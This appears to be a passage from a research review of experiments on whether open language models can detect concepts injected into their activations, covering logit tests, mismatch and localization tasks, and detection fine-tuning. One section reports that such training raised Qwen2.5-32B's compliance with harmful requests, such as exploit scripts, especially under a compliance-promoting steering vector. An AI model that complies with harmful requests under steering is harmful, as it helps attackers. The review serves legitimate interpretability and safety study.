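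The two studies hardly contradict each other. Both found that Llama 3.1 405B almost never detects and names a concept injected about two thirds of the way through the layers. Opus 4.1 does best at that depth, so the models really do differ. Running the post's strict test at layer 30 with a few dozen nouns would show whether any disagreement between the studies remains.

The author tentatively draws the broader conclusion that the ability Lindsey measured comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, at the scale of its largest models. Gemma 3 27B is evidence against this, since it was trained by Google, is a fraction of Llama's size, and detects and names concepts at roughly Claude's rate on Lindsey's prompt. The post mentions the Gemma work but describes it as work on Anthropic's models, which may be why the author doesn't treat it as a counterexample. The null result still counts against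 the idea that any sufficiently large assistant model will pass Lindsey's test at the depth where Claude passes it.

In the comments, a reader proposed that post-training isn't the explanation and cited *Introspection or entropy*. That paper attributes open models' apparent introspection to changes in their confidence and to the injected concept leaking into the answer. The author liked the idea but replied that the study included no Anthropic model, and that only someone at Anthropic could run its decisive test on Claude.

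## Fourteen open models tested with one protocol

Agastya Sridharan, the reader who cited *Introspection or entropy* in that exchange, also wrote it. He studies computer science and philosophy at Harvard and comments on LessWrong as agastya. For the 2026 post, he ran the same tests on 14 open models. Most of the other experiments differ in prompt, grader, layers and strengths as well as in the model, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

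The models come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Sridharan discusses ten of them individually: Gemma 1B and 27B, Llama 3B, Mistral 123B, OLMo 7B, and Qwen 1.7B, 8B, 14B, 32B and 235B. For each model he built vectors for 50 nouns and injected them at seven depths (about 14%, 28%, 43%, 57%, 71%, 86% and 100%) and five strengths (3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6). That makes 35 settings, or 1,750 injections per model for each question.

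Testing every model at the same relative depths makes them easier to compare, but using the same strengths doesn't help because raw vectors differ in length from model to model. Lederman and Mahowald used these same strengths on Qwen3-235B but needed strengths of 7 to 10 on Llama 3.1 405B, so Sridharan's range may suit some of his models much better than others.

He began with Lindsey's test in its usual free-answer form. He took the share of injected trials in which the model said yes and then named the right concept, and subtracted the share of control trials in which it said yes at all. In a later comment, he wrote that large open models have roughly the same false positive rate as Claude Opus 4.1 and called this "good directional evidence" that his conclusions extend to Claude. This evidence is weak because a model that always answers no has that false positive rate too.

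In his three main tests, he measures the yes/no logit difference at the first token of the answer instead of using free-form answers, so the results don't depend on sampling or on a grader.

### The logit test

Sridharan gives the model Lindsey's introduction and asks: "Did you detect an injected thought? Respond with only YES or NO." He then repeats the injection with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. The design draws heavily on *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the Harvard study of Llama 3.1 8B. The score for each model is

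score = (d₁ − d₀) − (f₁ − f₀)

where *d* is the logit difference on the detection question, *f* is the logit difference on the factual questions, and 1 and 0 mean with and without injection. A model that detects injections should score well above zero, because the vector is relevant to whether somebody injected a thought but not to the shape of the Earth.

The mean score is +0.013 and the median is −0.032, but individual models are far from zero in both directions.

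| Model | Score in the logit test |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama 3B | +3.27 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.35 |
| Qwen 8B | −0.52 |
| OLMo 7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen 32B | −2.83 |

Sridharan gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to +0.16 for the mean, which is surprisingly narrow for scores this spread out. If he had treated the 14 models as his sample, the four extreme scores alone would have widened the interval to at least ±1.1. The reported width would fit counting each of the 700 model-concept pairs as a separate observation. An interval calculated that way describes the average injection in these 14 models and can't be used to predict results for other models.

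He also checked whether the two shifts are correlated across injections. In many models they are, as Hahami and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation is weaker in Qwen 1.7B, 32B and 235B and in OLMo 7B. Three of those four also have extreme scores, so injection evidently affects the two kinds of question differently in these models. That difference alone doesn't show that any of them detects anything, because two of the three scores are strongly negative.

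### Regression towards uncertainty

Sridharan thinks the shifts mostly depend on how sure the model was before the injection. He plotted each question's starting logit difference against its average shift. Questions the model initially answered with a firm no shifted furthest towards yes, and questions that started near zero shifted less. He concludes that injection makes a model less sure of whatever answer it was going to give. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet had already proposed noise as the explanation, but hadn't tested it against the alternative of a push towards yes.

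The numbers below are invented. The injection removes 40% of every logit difference.

| Question | Logit difference before | After | Shift | Chance of "yes" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −6 | +4 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Is the Earth round? | +10 | +6 | −4 | 99.995% | 99.75% |
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | −1.8 | +1.2 | 5% | 14% |

The model's firm no to one factual question and firm yes to another both move four logits towards zero, and it still gets both facts right almost every time. Its answer to the detection question moves much less in logits, but the chance of a yes nearly triples because that answer started closer to the threshold. In Sridharan's account, the vector then supplies the name of the concept because it is still active while the model writes, a second step he calls concept leakage.

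A late injection should cause some loss of confidence, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before converting it into logits. Suppose the stream has length 100, and the experimenter adds a vector of the same length at right angles to it that favours neither yes nor no. The sum has length 141. Rescaling then shrinks the original contents to 71% of their previous size, and a logit difference of −10 becomes −7.1. Earlier injections are harder to analyse because later layers process the result. Sridharan leaves the mechanism open, but suggests that injection may push the residual stream outside the range that later layers have learned to handle.

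Sridharan's figures for Qwen 32B fit this account well, but they also show a problem with the score. Without injection, the model's average logit difference was −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the facts. Injection raised the first by 0.72 and the second by 3.55, which gives the score of −2.83. These shifts are 30% and 40% of the starting values, so injection moved both averages a similar proportion of the way to zero. Sridharan takes the small first shift to mean that the model's answer about detection barely responds to injection, but the score would still have been about −2.6 if both averages had moved exactly 40%.

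A strongly negative score may therefore mean only that the detection question started closer to zero than the facts did. The same averages would look like weak detection if converted into probabilities, because the chance of a yes rises from roughly 8% to 16% on the detection question but only from 0.01% to 0.5% on the facts.

The positive scores need the same check. Losing confidence can at most reduce a question's starting value to zero. For this alone to produce Qwen 1.7B's +4.14, the detection question would have to start at least 4.14 logits further towards no than the factual questions, or more than 10 logits further if injection removed only 40% of the starting values. If the gap is smaller than that, lost confidence can't explain the score, and Qwen 1.7B, the smallest Qwen model in the table, would be one of the better candidates for a real effect.

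### Turning the questions round

A push towards yes and a loss of confidence have the same effect on "Is the Earth flat?", so Sridharan reversed the questions. The new factual questions had an obvious yes answer, such as whether the Earth is round, and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" When the same vectors are injected, a push towards yes should make the model surer that the Earth is round, and a loss of confidence should make it less sure. A model that detects the injection should move towards no on the detection question, and move further than it does on the factual questions.

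Injection shifted answers to the factual questions towards "no" in Qwen 8B, 14B and 235B and in Gemma 27B, as a loss of confidence would. It shifted them towards "yes" in Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B.

The answers about the control trial were more erratic. Qwen 14B moved strongly towards yes, so injecting a thought made it more inclined to say that nobody had injected one. Gemma 1B also moved towards yes. Qwen 235B moved towards no, but its answers to the factual questions moved the same way, so the shift doesn't look like detection. Mistral 123B moved towards no on the control trial and towards yes on the factual questions, which is the pattern Sridharan says an introspecting model should produce. He treats it as one of several noisy results. With 14 models and a test this erratic, one success could easily be luck, but the Mistral result deserves a second run with differently worded questions.

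The reversed detection question is a problem because it has no obvious starting answer. The model has just learned that half the trials are controls, and Sridharan suspects its answer partly reflects confusion about the set-up. If a model starts at no, a loss of confidence would move it towards yes, as happened with Qwen 14B. When he pools the questions from both versions and sorts them by their starting values instead of by model, most of the irregularities disappear, and large differences in either direction shrink towards zero.

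### Where the account falls short

Some open models shift from "no" to "yes" well beyond what a loss of confidence can explain, since that could raise the probability of "yes" to only 50%. Kulveit and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of up to 96.6% in Qwen2.5-72B, which requires an average probability of "yes" of at least 93% with an injection and at most 7% without one. Even with the accurate description and the document on introspection, the same reasoning gives at least 77% with an injection and at most 23% without one.

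Gemma 3 27B is a similar case, since it reported some concepts in every trial. It never reported random vectors, which should also have occasionally made it answer yes if noise could do so.

A loss of confidence also can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the poetic text and the accurate question, because that model began almost undecided and injection moved it towards answering no.

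Lederman and Mahowald's results for plain factual questions also fit poorly with Sridharan's account. In Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injection mostly strengthened a correct "no" inside the model, whereas a loss of confidence would have weakened it. Sridharan found that injection moved Qwen3-235B towards "no" on questions whose correct answer is "yes". The two findings suggest that injection pushes this model towards "no" on plain factual questions, whichever answer it would otherwise give. A shift towards "yes" on the detection question would then be harder to dismiss. The comparison is rough, because Lederman and Mahowald measured middle layers and Sridharan measured the final output.

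Kulveit's team included eight questions with an obvious yes, such as whether water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't refute Sridharan, because when the probability is close to 100%, a large drop in the logit difference barely changes it. In the invented example above, the logit difference for whether the Earth is round falls by 40%, but the probability of "yes" falls by only about 0.25 points.

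Injection probably causes regression towards uncertainty, which can explain why a model occasionally answers yes. It is a much weaker explanation for a model that answers yes nearly every time there is an injection and almost never when there isn't.

### Asking about one concept and injecting another

The mismatch test checks whether the model's answer depends on the content of the injected thought. The experimenter tells the model that they may have injected a thought about oceans and asks, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" In some runs the injected vector is the one for oceans, and in others it is for an unrelated concept, such as masquerades, chosen from the five whose vectors point in the most different directions. Sridharan measures how far each injection moves the answer towards yes and subtracts the mismatched shift from the matched one.

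None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant gap. In most of them, about half of the 50 concepts had a positive gap, as expected by chance.

This is a more impressive null result than the average of zero in the logit test. Even a model that can't introspect might show some gap, because an oceans vector could make the word "oceans" in the question stand out. Lederman and Mahowald explain the list experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B this way.

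However, another effect could work in the opposite direction. If a model responds to internal states that don't fit their context, then when the question is about oceans, an oceans vector should disturb it less and a masquerades vector more. The two effects might cancel out. An experimenter could separate them by mentioning oceans elsewhere in the prompt and asking only whether there is an injected thought.

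Sridharan accepts that open models sometimes meet Lindsey's conditions of accuracy and grounding, but points out that a thermometer meets them too. He therefore focuses on the other two conditions, internality and metacognitive representation, and argues that the absence of a gap is evidence that the models fail both.

His conclusion about internality doesn't follow. In this test the model hasn't written anything, so any influence of the vector on the answer is internal.

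His conclusion about metacognitive representation is too broad. The result is good evidence that the answers aren't based on a representation such as "I have an injected thought about oceans". But a content-agnostic detector, like the one Lederman and Mahowald propose for Qwen3-235B, would fail the mismatch test even if it correctly detected whether an injection had occurred.

### Vogel's reply

In the comments on *Introspection or entropy*, a reader noticed that its results seem to conflict with *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Sridharan answered that he had tested many more models and concepts and had measured logits instead of probabilities. Vogel, who wrote the earlier post, replied that the experiments differ. Vogel had checked Sridharan's code and found that it adds the vector at every token after the starting point, including while the model answers. Vogel's code switches the vector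 off before the question.

Vogel gives two reasons why this matters. Adding a vector affects more than the intended concept, so leaving it on adds noise to the logits that Sridharan measures. Leaving it on also makes the model more likely to name the concept, so a correct answer proves little. With the vector off, Vogel argues, the model can identify the concept only by using its earlier internal states. In the best case from the revised paper, the readout picked the injected concept from the list 99.9% of the time for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth, but never for cats or bread. A general loss of confidence wouldn't produce that pattern.

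The first reason applies to all three of Sridharan's main tests. The model writes nothing in them, but the vector is active at the token where he reads the logits. The second reason applies only to his initial replication with free answers, since the model never has to name a concept in the mismatch test.

It is unclear how much disturbance during the answer matters. When Lederman and Mahowald switched the vector off at the end of the question, Qwen3-235B reported injections about as often as before, which suggests that disturbance during the answer doesn't cause that model to say yes. But the vector was still active while the model read the question, unlike in Vogel's design. Switching the vector off earlier also doesn't remove every disturbance, because the altered keys and values remain in the cache and could still make the model less sure of its answers.

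Vogel is right that the 14-model study doesn't test designs that switch the vector off. But that reply doesn't apply to studies that leave it on, which include Lindsey's work on Claude and most of the work on Gemma. Sridharan's mismatch and inversion tests would be easy to run with the vector off, and the result would show whether the disagreement comes from injection timing or from the choice of models and prompts.

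### What an average over 35 settings can hide

The mean score of +0.013 is an average across models. Large positive and negative scores cancel out, so the typical model may not score near zero. Each model's score is itself an average over seven depths and five strengths, and detection in other studies depends heavily on both.

This could matter a lot for Qwen3-235B. Lederman and Mahowald found that its reports of injections clearly outnumbered its yes answers to their strictest control questions at layers 20 to 30 and strengths of 5 to 6. Only one of Sridharan's seven depths (28%) and two of his five strengths (5 and 6) fall in those ranges, which makes two settings out of 35. If detection added 5 logits in those two settings and nothing elsewhere, the model's average score would be 10 ÷ 35, or about 0.29. A disadvantage of about 0.3 logits in each of the other 33 settings would cancel that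 out.

Some of the settings could hardly show detection. At 100% of the depth, the model has no layers left to detect the vector, so the injection can only change the output directly. Sridharan's breakdown for Qwen 8B fits this. The correlation between the detection shift and the factual shift is 0.40 at 14% of the depth and 0.996 near the end. Late injections shift the answers to both questions together, almost regardless of what the model could do with an earlier injection, yet the average weights them the same as any other setting.

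The breakdown also gives some support to Sridharan's conclusion. The best depth is 28% in Qwen 8B and 55% in Qwen 14B, so the three mid-sized Qwen models don't share a depth at which detection works. Stronger injections also lower the average score, from −0.29 at strength 3.5 to −0.84 at strength 6 in Qwen 8B, and from −2.09 to −3.56 in Qwen 32B. If detection needed a strong injection, the scores should have improved somewhere in that range. The comparison is confounded, however, because a stronger injection also removes more of each question's starting value, which lowers the score whenever the facts start further from zero.

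Averaging across depths could also weaken the mismatch result, because it would shrink a gap that exists at only one or two depths. The null result in all 14 models, with about half the concepts on each side of zero, makes a large gap unlikely but doesn't rule out one at only one or two depths. *OWMI*, an August 2026 project that tested eight open models from seven laboratories, made more than 78,000 measurements and also found that the models' yes/no reports failed to pick out real interventions.

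Reporting only the best of 35 settings would have the opposite problem, because one of them will look good by chance. Choosing the setting with one group of concepts and testing it on another avoids both problems. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, which is also in Sridharan's sample, and injected at about 60% of its depth. Sridharan's nearest depth is 57%, so only five of his 35 settings for Gemma are close to the layer where the effect is known to be strong. Splitting his 50 concepts in the same way would make it possible to test each of the 14 models at its own best setting without chance inflating the results.

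## Tests that do not rely on a yes or no answer

A researcher can measure the yes-bias with control questions and subtract it, or can word the test so that the bias doesn't help the model answer correctly. In the second kind of test, the experimenter tells the model that an injection has taken place and asks for a fact about it. The possible answers, such as "sentence 2" and "sentence 4", are equally affirmative. The comparison of injection strengths in Llama 3.1 8B worked this way, as did the test in Godet's December 2025 post, *Introspection via localization*.

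### Which of five sentences?

Godet starts with the usual introduction about injecting thoughts, followed by five numbered sentences drawn from a list of 100, such as "The dog barks loudly." He then asks where the injected thought is and starts the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to produce a number.

Suppose the concept is bread. Godet adds the bread vector at every token of sentence 3 and nowhere else, so the right answer is "3". He then moves the same vector to each of the other four sentences in turn, leaving the text unchanged, and collects a number each time. If *p*(i | j) is the probability that the model answers *i* when the vector is in sentence *j*, then

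accuracy = [p(1 | 1) + p(2 | 2) + p(3 | 3) + p(4 | 4) + p(5 | 5)] / 5

If the vector's location has no effect on the answer, the five terms are the probabilities of five different answers. They can't add up to more than 1, so accuracy can't exceed 20% on average. This limit applies to a model that always prefers "3", a model that the bread vector pushes towards "3" wherever it is, and a model that noise has reduced to guessing. A bias towards "yes" can't help either, because the "yes" is already written. To beat 20%, a model needs information about where the vector is, which has to come from its activations because the words never change.

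Godet tested many open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, injecting at a quarter of their depth with a strength of 10 and collecting 500 predictions from each. Models began to beat 20% at around 1 billion parameters, and accuracy rose with size. When he varied the layer in Gemma 3 27B, accuracy reached 98% at layer 18 of 62, though this was based on only 50 predictions. *Detecting the Disturbance*, the Harvard study of Llama 3.1 8B, includes a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%. Llama's best accuracy was 88%, with the injection at layer 2.

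These rates are far higher than any open model's detection rate on Lindsey's prompt. Godet suggests that Lindsey's test requires a model to notice the injection and be willing to report it, and that small models fail mostly at the second part. Alternatively, finding the injected sentence may be an easier task that a model can do without noticing an injection.

### Finding the odd sentence

A reader of the post kept Godet's injections in Qwen2.5-14B but changed the question. Chance is 20% throughout.

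| Question | Answers naming the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| Where is the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which sentence is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which sentence stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which sentence do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which sentence is most concrete? | 1.0% |

The low figures rule out one simple explanation, that the vector makes its sentence stand out so much that the model gives that sentence's number whatever it is asked. Godet also asked the question about preference, and accuracy was at chance.

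Godet's 90% result is more open to question. He built his vectors from pairs that went from specific to general, such as dog to animal, so injecting them may well have made a sentence seem more abstract. The model could then compare the five sentences, find one that seems strange or vague, and give its number as the most sensible answer to a question about injected thoughts. Godet replied that an injected thought would naturally seem more abstract or stand out, and that the result confirmed some introspective awareness.

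Another reader altered the text of one sentence instead of injecting a concept. When that sentence contained typos, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 27B both named it as the location of the injected thought every time. They also named a sentence in French 87% of the time. When one sentence had typos and a different one had the injection, the model chose the typos 94% of the time and the injection 6%. Warning the model that one sentence might be an odd-looking decoy made almost no difference. With French as the decoy, it chose the injected sentence 60% of the time and the French one 37%. The models seem to treat an injection as one kind of oddity among several, more noticeable than a switch to French but less noticeable than typos.

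Zou and colleagues ran a similar test with ten positions on three small models, and their controls show that not every oddity leads a model to pick its position. The models scored above chance (10%) even when the position labels were shuffled, so they weren't relying on a fixed link between a label and its place. When the researchers replaced the text at one position with the concept's own word and injected nothing, the models seldom picked that position. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance, although Godet had expected them to work about as well. So neither the length of the injected vector nor an unexpected word can explain the result by itself. Typos may be a much stronger oddity than a correctly spelt noun.

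The Harvard researchers used a five-sentence version of the test to study how Llama 3.1 8B finds the injected sentence. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most towards the injected sentence on every trial. The right answer formed over many more layers, with accuracy according to the logit lens rising from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The researchers conclude that Llama detects injections with the same general-purpose machinery it uses for ordinary text, not with special circuits for introspection.

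### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh et al., May 2026, revised August 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense.

One condition that Singh and colleagues set is privileged access, meaning that a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They show how easily a test can miss this condition, using an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that involves no injection. Ji-An's team sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but the labels came from a direction in the activations that separated descriptions of unethical acts from harmless ones, so a model could label a new sentence just by reading it.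 Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before computing the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

Concept injection meets this condition by design, and so does Godet's test.

The other condition is second-order computation. The model has to form a representation about one of its own representations, such as "my normal state was manipulated", and its report has to come from that second representation. Singh and colleagues compare this with reflection in some programming languages. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its activations, and the question is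 whether it also has something like descriptions of them.

A high score doesn't show whether a model detects that somebody changed its activations or only that something is unusual. In both Lindsey's and Godet's designs, the activations are unusual on exactly the trials where somebody has tampered with them, so either kind of model would score equally well. Singh and colleagues argue that success on the test doesn't support the strong kind of introspection that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. They don't accuse Lindsey of claiming that kind, and they accept that there are looser definitions, on which people know their own minds by inference, that are easier to meet.

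### Injected, manipulated or neither

Singh and colleagues use trials with manipulated prompts, which contain statements such as "Nothing matters except X", to separate "unusual" from "tampered with". In the three-option version, the model has to say whether the experimenter injected a thought, manipulated the prompt or did nothing, so it can't just answer "yes", and chance is 33%.

The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. None that had passed the ordinary two-option test could reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. The question was worded in two ways, and these are Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the more conversational version.

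| What the experimenter did | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a thought | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Llama's answers on the injected trials split almost evenly between the two kinds of tampering, so Singh and colleagues count this as a failure and a sign of general sensitivity to anomalies.

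The table gives evidence of some detection, since Llama reported some kind of tampering on 78% of injected trials and on 34% of trials where nothing had happened. It was poor at distinguishing kinds of tampering, although it answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. Part of that gap exists because it reported tampering more often after injections. When it did report tampering, it attributed it to an injection on 52% of injected trials and 38% of manipulated-prompt trials. The rates vary a lot from concept to concept, so this is at most a weak ability to tell the difference.

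In Qwen2.5-72B, which failed even the two-option test, there was no detection to call specific or unspecific.

The test is also a less direct measure of introspection, because a model can classify the trials with manipulated text correctly just by reading its prompt. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless answered "nothing" on 55% of those trials, which suggests it didn't understand what counts as manipulating a prompt. A model that is confused about the categories could fail the test regardless of how much access it has to its activations.

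The two-option results are also hard to interpret because manipulated prompts contain visible clues. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of injected trials, none of the ordinary trials and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. A single anomaly detector could produce both nonzero rates. But Gemma might also have used two different signals, its activations on the injected trials and the strange instructions in the text on the others. In either case, reporting an injection was the only available way to indicate that something was wrong.

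The choice of layer makes the task even harder. The best results for Llama 3.1 70B came from injecting at layer 2 of 80, where the residual stream has had little processing beyond the input words, so changing it is close to changing the text. A model might more easily distinguish a later injection from a strange prompt, although the later layers included in the search scored worse.

None of this shows that these models know somebody has tampered with their activations. Anyone who claims they do has to support it, and no open model's results on this test provide that support. Singh and colleagues wouldn't accept a pass as sufficient, because they also want evidence from inside the model. A model that fails could still have what Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen3-235B, a detector that registers an anomaly without its content. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that such a detector may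 not register the anomaly's source either.

### Disturbing a model without injecting a concept

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the full account of *OWMI*, the project with more than 78,000 measurements. While a model works on a question from an ordinary benchmark, Ferrara blanks out, weakens or replaces part of its computation (the residual stream at one layer, a single attention head or a feature). He then asks the model whether anything changed, how confident it is in that answer, and where the change was. He adds no concept, so the model has nothing to name and no vector pushes a word like "bread" into its answer.

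The eight models range from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. Ferrara compares each disturbed run with a sham run, in which he asks the same questions but alters nothing. He measures the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed run gets a higher score for reporting a change than a randomly chosen sham run, counting ties as half. The pooled result was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

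That figure comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on just two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and neither varies its answer much. In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen's answer was that nothing had changed on every scorable disturbed and sham run, while Mistral's was that something had changed on 95% of disturbed runs and 90% of sham runs. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, regardless of its internal state. Ferrara's result therefore very tightly limits how much these answers reveal, but his test could not have detected a shift in probabilities like the one in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Two of the other models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mostly failed to give a scorable answer.

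A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell disturbed runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral at the layer where Ferrara intervened. A few layers later, it made no errors on held-out runs. The activations therefore contained information about the disturbance that the models' answers didn't reflect.

One of Ferrara's controls complicates the conclusion that none of the models can report a change. When he disturbed the same layer with random vectors, GLM-4 9B reported a change on 38% of runs, compared with 4.5% of sham runs and 6.7% of runs with the main intervention. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B also reported random vectors more often than the main intervention. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general. In Lindsey's test, 38% against 4.5% would count as detection, at least until someone used unrelated questions to check for a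 yes-bias. The null result may therefore depend partly on the kind of disturbance.

Ferrara learned little from asking the models which layer had been disturbed. On 967 of 1,184 disturbed runs, they said they couldn't name one. Godet instead asked which sentence had been disturbed, since a model can see the sentences in its prompt, and he wrote the beginning of the model's answer to force it to give one.

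Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on disturbed runs. Confidence separated the two kinds of run better than the answer did, with a score of 0.647 against 0.5. A bias toward answering yes can't produce this result because the answer never changed.

Ferrara considers the finding established for this one model, but its estimate was the largest of eight, and the next largest, for GLM-4 9B, was only 0.571. The margin of error is also probably too small. Ferrara's range of 0.572 to 0.723 treats all 190 runs as independent, but they come from only 24 benchmark questions, each used up to four times in each condition. If the repeats added no new information, the range would be about twice as wide and would just include 0.5.

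Even if the effect is real, lower confidence needn't mean that Qwen detected anything. Sridharan argues that a disturbance makes a model less sure of any answer. If so, it would lower the model's stated confidence too. Ferrara could test this by asking Qwen, during the same interventions, how confident it is that the Earth is round. If that confidence fell just as far, the drop would be a general effect of the disturbance rather than a sign that Qwen suspected a change.

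## Small models taught to detect injections

A small model that denies an injection may lack usable information about it, or may have the information and not report it. Ferrara's classifier results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest the second, but a classifier can pick up information that the model's own later layers never use. A more direct test is whether training can teach the model to report injections. Lindsey had speculated that a little explicit training might remove many of the differences between models.

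### DeepSeek-7B before and after training

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B, a 32-layer model, to detect injections. He scaled each concept vector to length 1 and added it at layer 20, only to the last token of the prompt, at strengths from 40 to 100.

Before training, the model claimed to notice an injected thought on 3 of 240 injected trials (1.2%) and 4 of 60 control trials (6.7%), so the three successes aren't evidence of detection. It usually replied that it was an AI language model and couldn't detect thoughts.

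Fonseca Rivera then trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. Here the matrices were about 0.45% of the model's size. He used 40 concepts and five wordings of the question. Half the training examples had an injection and the answer "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. The other half had no injection and the answer "I do not detect any injected thoughts."

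On 20 new concepts, the trained model detected 95% of injections at every strength. It also named the concept in 85% of trials at strength 40, but in only 55% at strength 100, where it more often got stuck repeating itself. It made no false reports in 60 control trials, but these are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests because, with no concept injected, they can differ only in question wording and random sampling. When the model gave a wrong name, it sometimes used a training word, such as "lie" for "origami", much as Qwen3-235B defaulted to "apple".

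Fonseca Rivera argues that the model meets Lindsey's internality criterion because it reports the injection before naming the concept. The order proves little by itself, because the training sentence always has that order. But both training answers begin with "I", so the model's second word is the first to show which answer it is giving. By then the vector is already off and the text contains no hint of the concept, so the model must be using information the injection left inside it.

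### Seven models and 121 new concepts

Fonseca Rivera and David Africa later expanded the work to seven models in the paper *Steering Awareness*: DeepSeek 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, QwQ 32B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the models on 500 concepts, including verbs, adjectives and foreign words. The training set had 6,000 detection examples, half of them with an injection, and 828 multiple-choice questions. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions so that the models wouldn't lose their other abilities. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU.

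The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%, with no false positives. Gemma 2 9B, less than a third of its size, did almost as well. These are its results at a strength of 4 on the five groups of test concepts:

| Test concepts | Examples | Detected | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | violin, sandwich | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Abstract nouns | justice, entropy | 93.3% | 78.3% |
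| Verbs and adjectives | running, fragile | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Specialised kinds of text | SQL queries, chess notation | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Words in 13 languages | German, Swahili | 91.5% | 76.9% |

The concepts were new, but the training list already covered most of their categories, including abstract nouns, verbs, technical terms and foreign words. DeepSeek 7B, the standout model in the first paper, reached only 50% in the new set-up. A model's score after training therefore depends a good deal on how it was trained, and a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

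### Noise, misleading prompts and other kinds of vector

A trained model might have learned to output "I detect" in response to any disturbance. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected 50 random vectors per model, each as long as a concept vector. The models reported no injection in 94% of these trials, so vector length alone can't explain their reports of detecting concepts.

When the injected vector was random, "no injection" counted as the right answer because random vectors have no meaning. But injecting a random vector also alters the model's activations, so the answer is wrong as a report of tampering. The trained models seem to have learned to recognise concept-like directions, which is a narrower skill than detecting tampering.

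A test with other kinds of vector also suggests that the models had not become general anomaly detectors. The researchers built concept vectors by ten methods, including averaging, training classifiers and finding the main direction of variation, with a random direction as the control. The models detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones they had trained on, but not vectors that pointed elsewhere, which a general anomaly detector should also have detected.

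The researchers also tried to mislead the models with text. In one test, the prompt named the wrong concept: "I am injecting a thought about joy. Do you detect it?" When "fear" was injected, a trained model answered that it detected fear, not joy. In another test, the context was full of remarks about a concept other than the injected one. Some of these injections went undetected, with detection rates of 70% at a strength of 2 and 84% at a strength of 16. The first test is a good sign that the name comes from the activations, because a model guessing from the prompt would have said "joy". The second shows that text can still prevent a model from detecting a weak injection.

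Detection training made Qwen2.5-32B more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave it 100 of them, such as one for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Without any injection, it complied with 1 before the training and 23 afterwards. When they injected a vector that promotes compliance, at the highest strength, it complied with 19 before the training and 55 afterwards. So the ability to report injections evidently didn't help the model resist one. Much of the increase was present without the vector, however, and they suspect that the fine-tuning undid some of the model's safety training.

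### Training a 1B model to find the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on Godet's task, in which the vector is injected into one of ten sentences. Each pass through the training data had 1,000 examples, and they rewarded only the correct sentence number. They tested the models on 50 concepts held out of training.

The 1B model had shown no sign of the ability before training. Training raised its accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance is 10%. At its best setting, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 100%. The 3B model rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on average and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training used injections only at layers 0 to 15, which is all of the 1B model but half of the 8B model, while the averages cover every layer. The larger models' smaller gains therefore don't mean that they learn less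 well.

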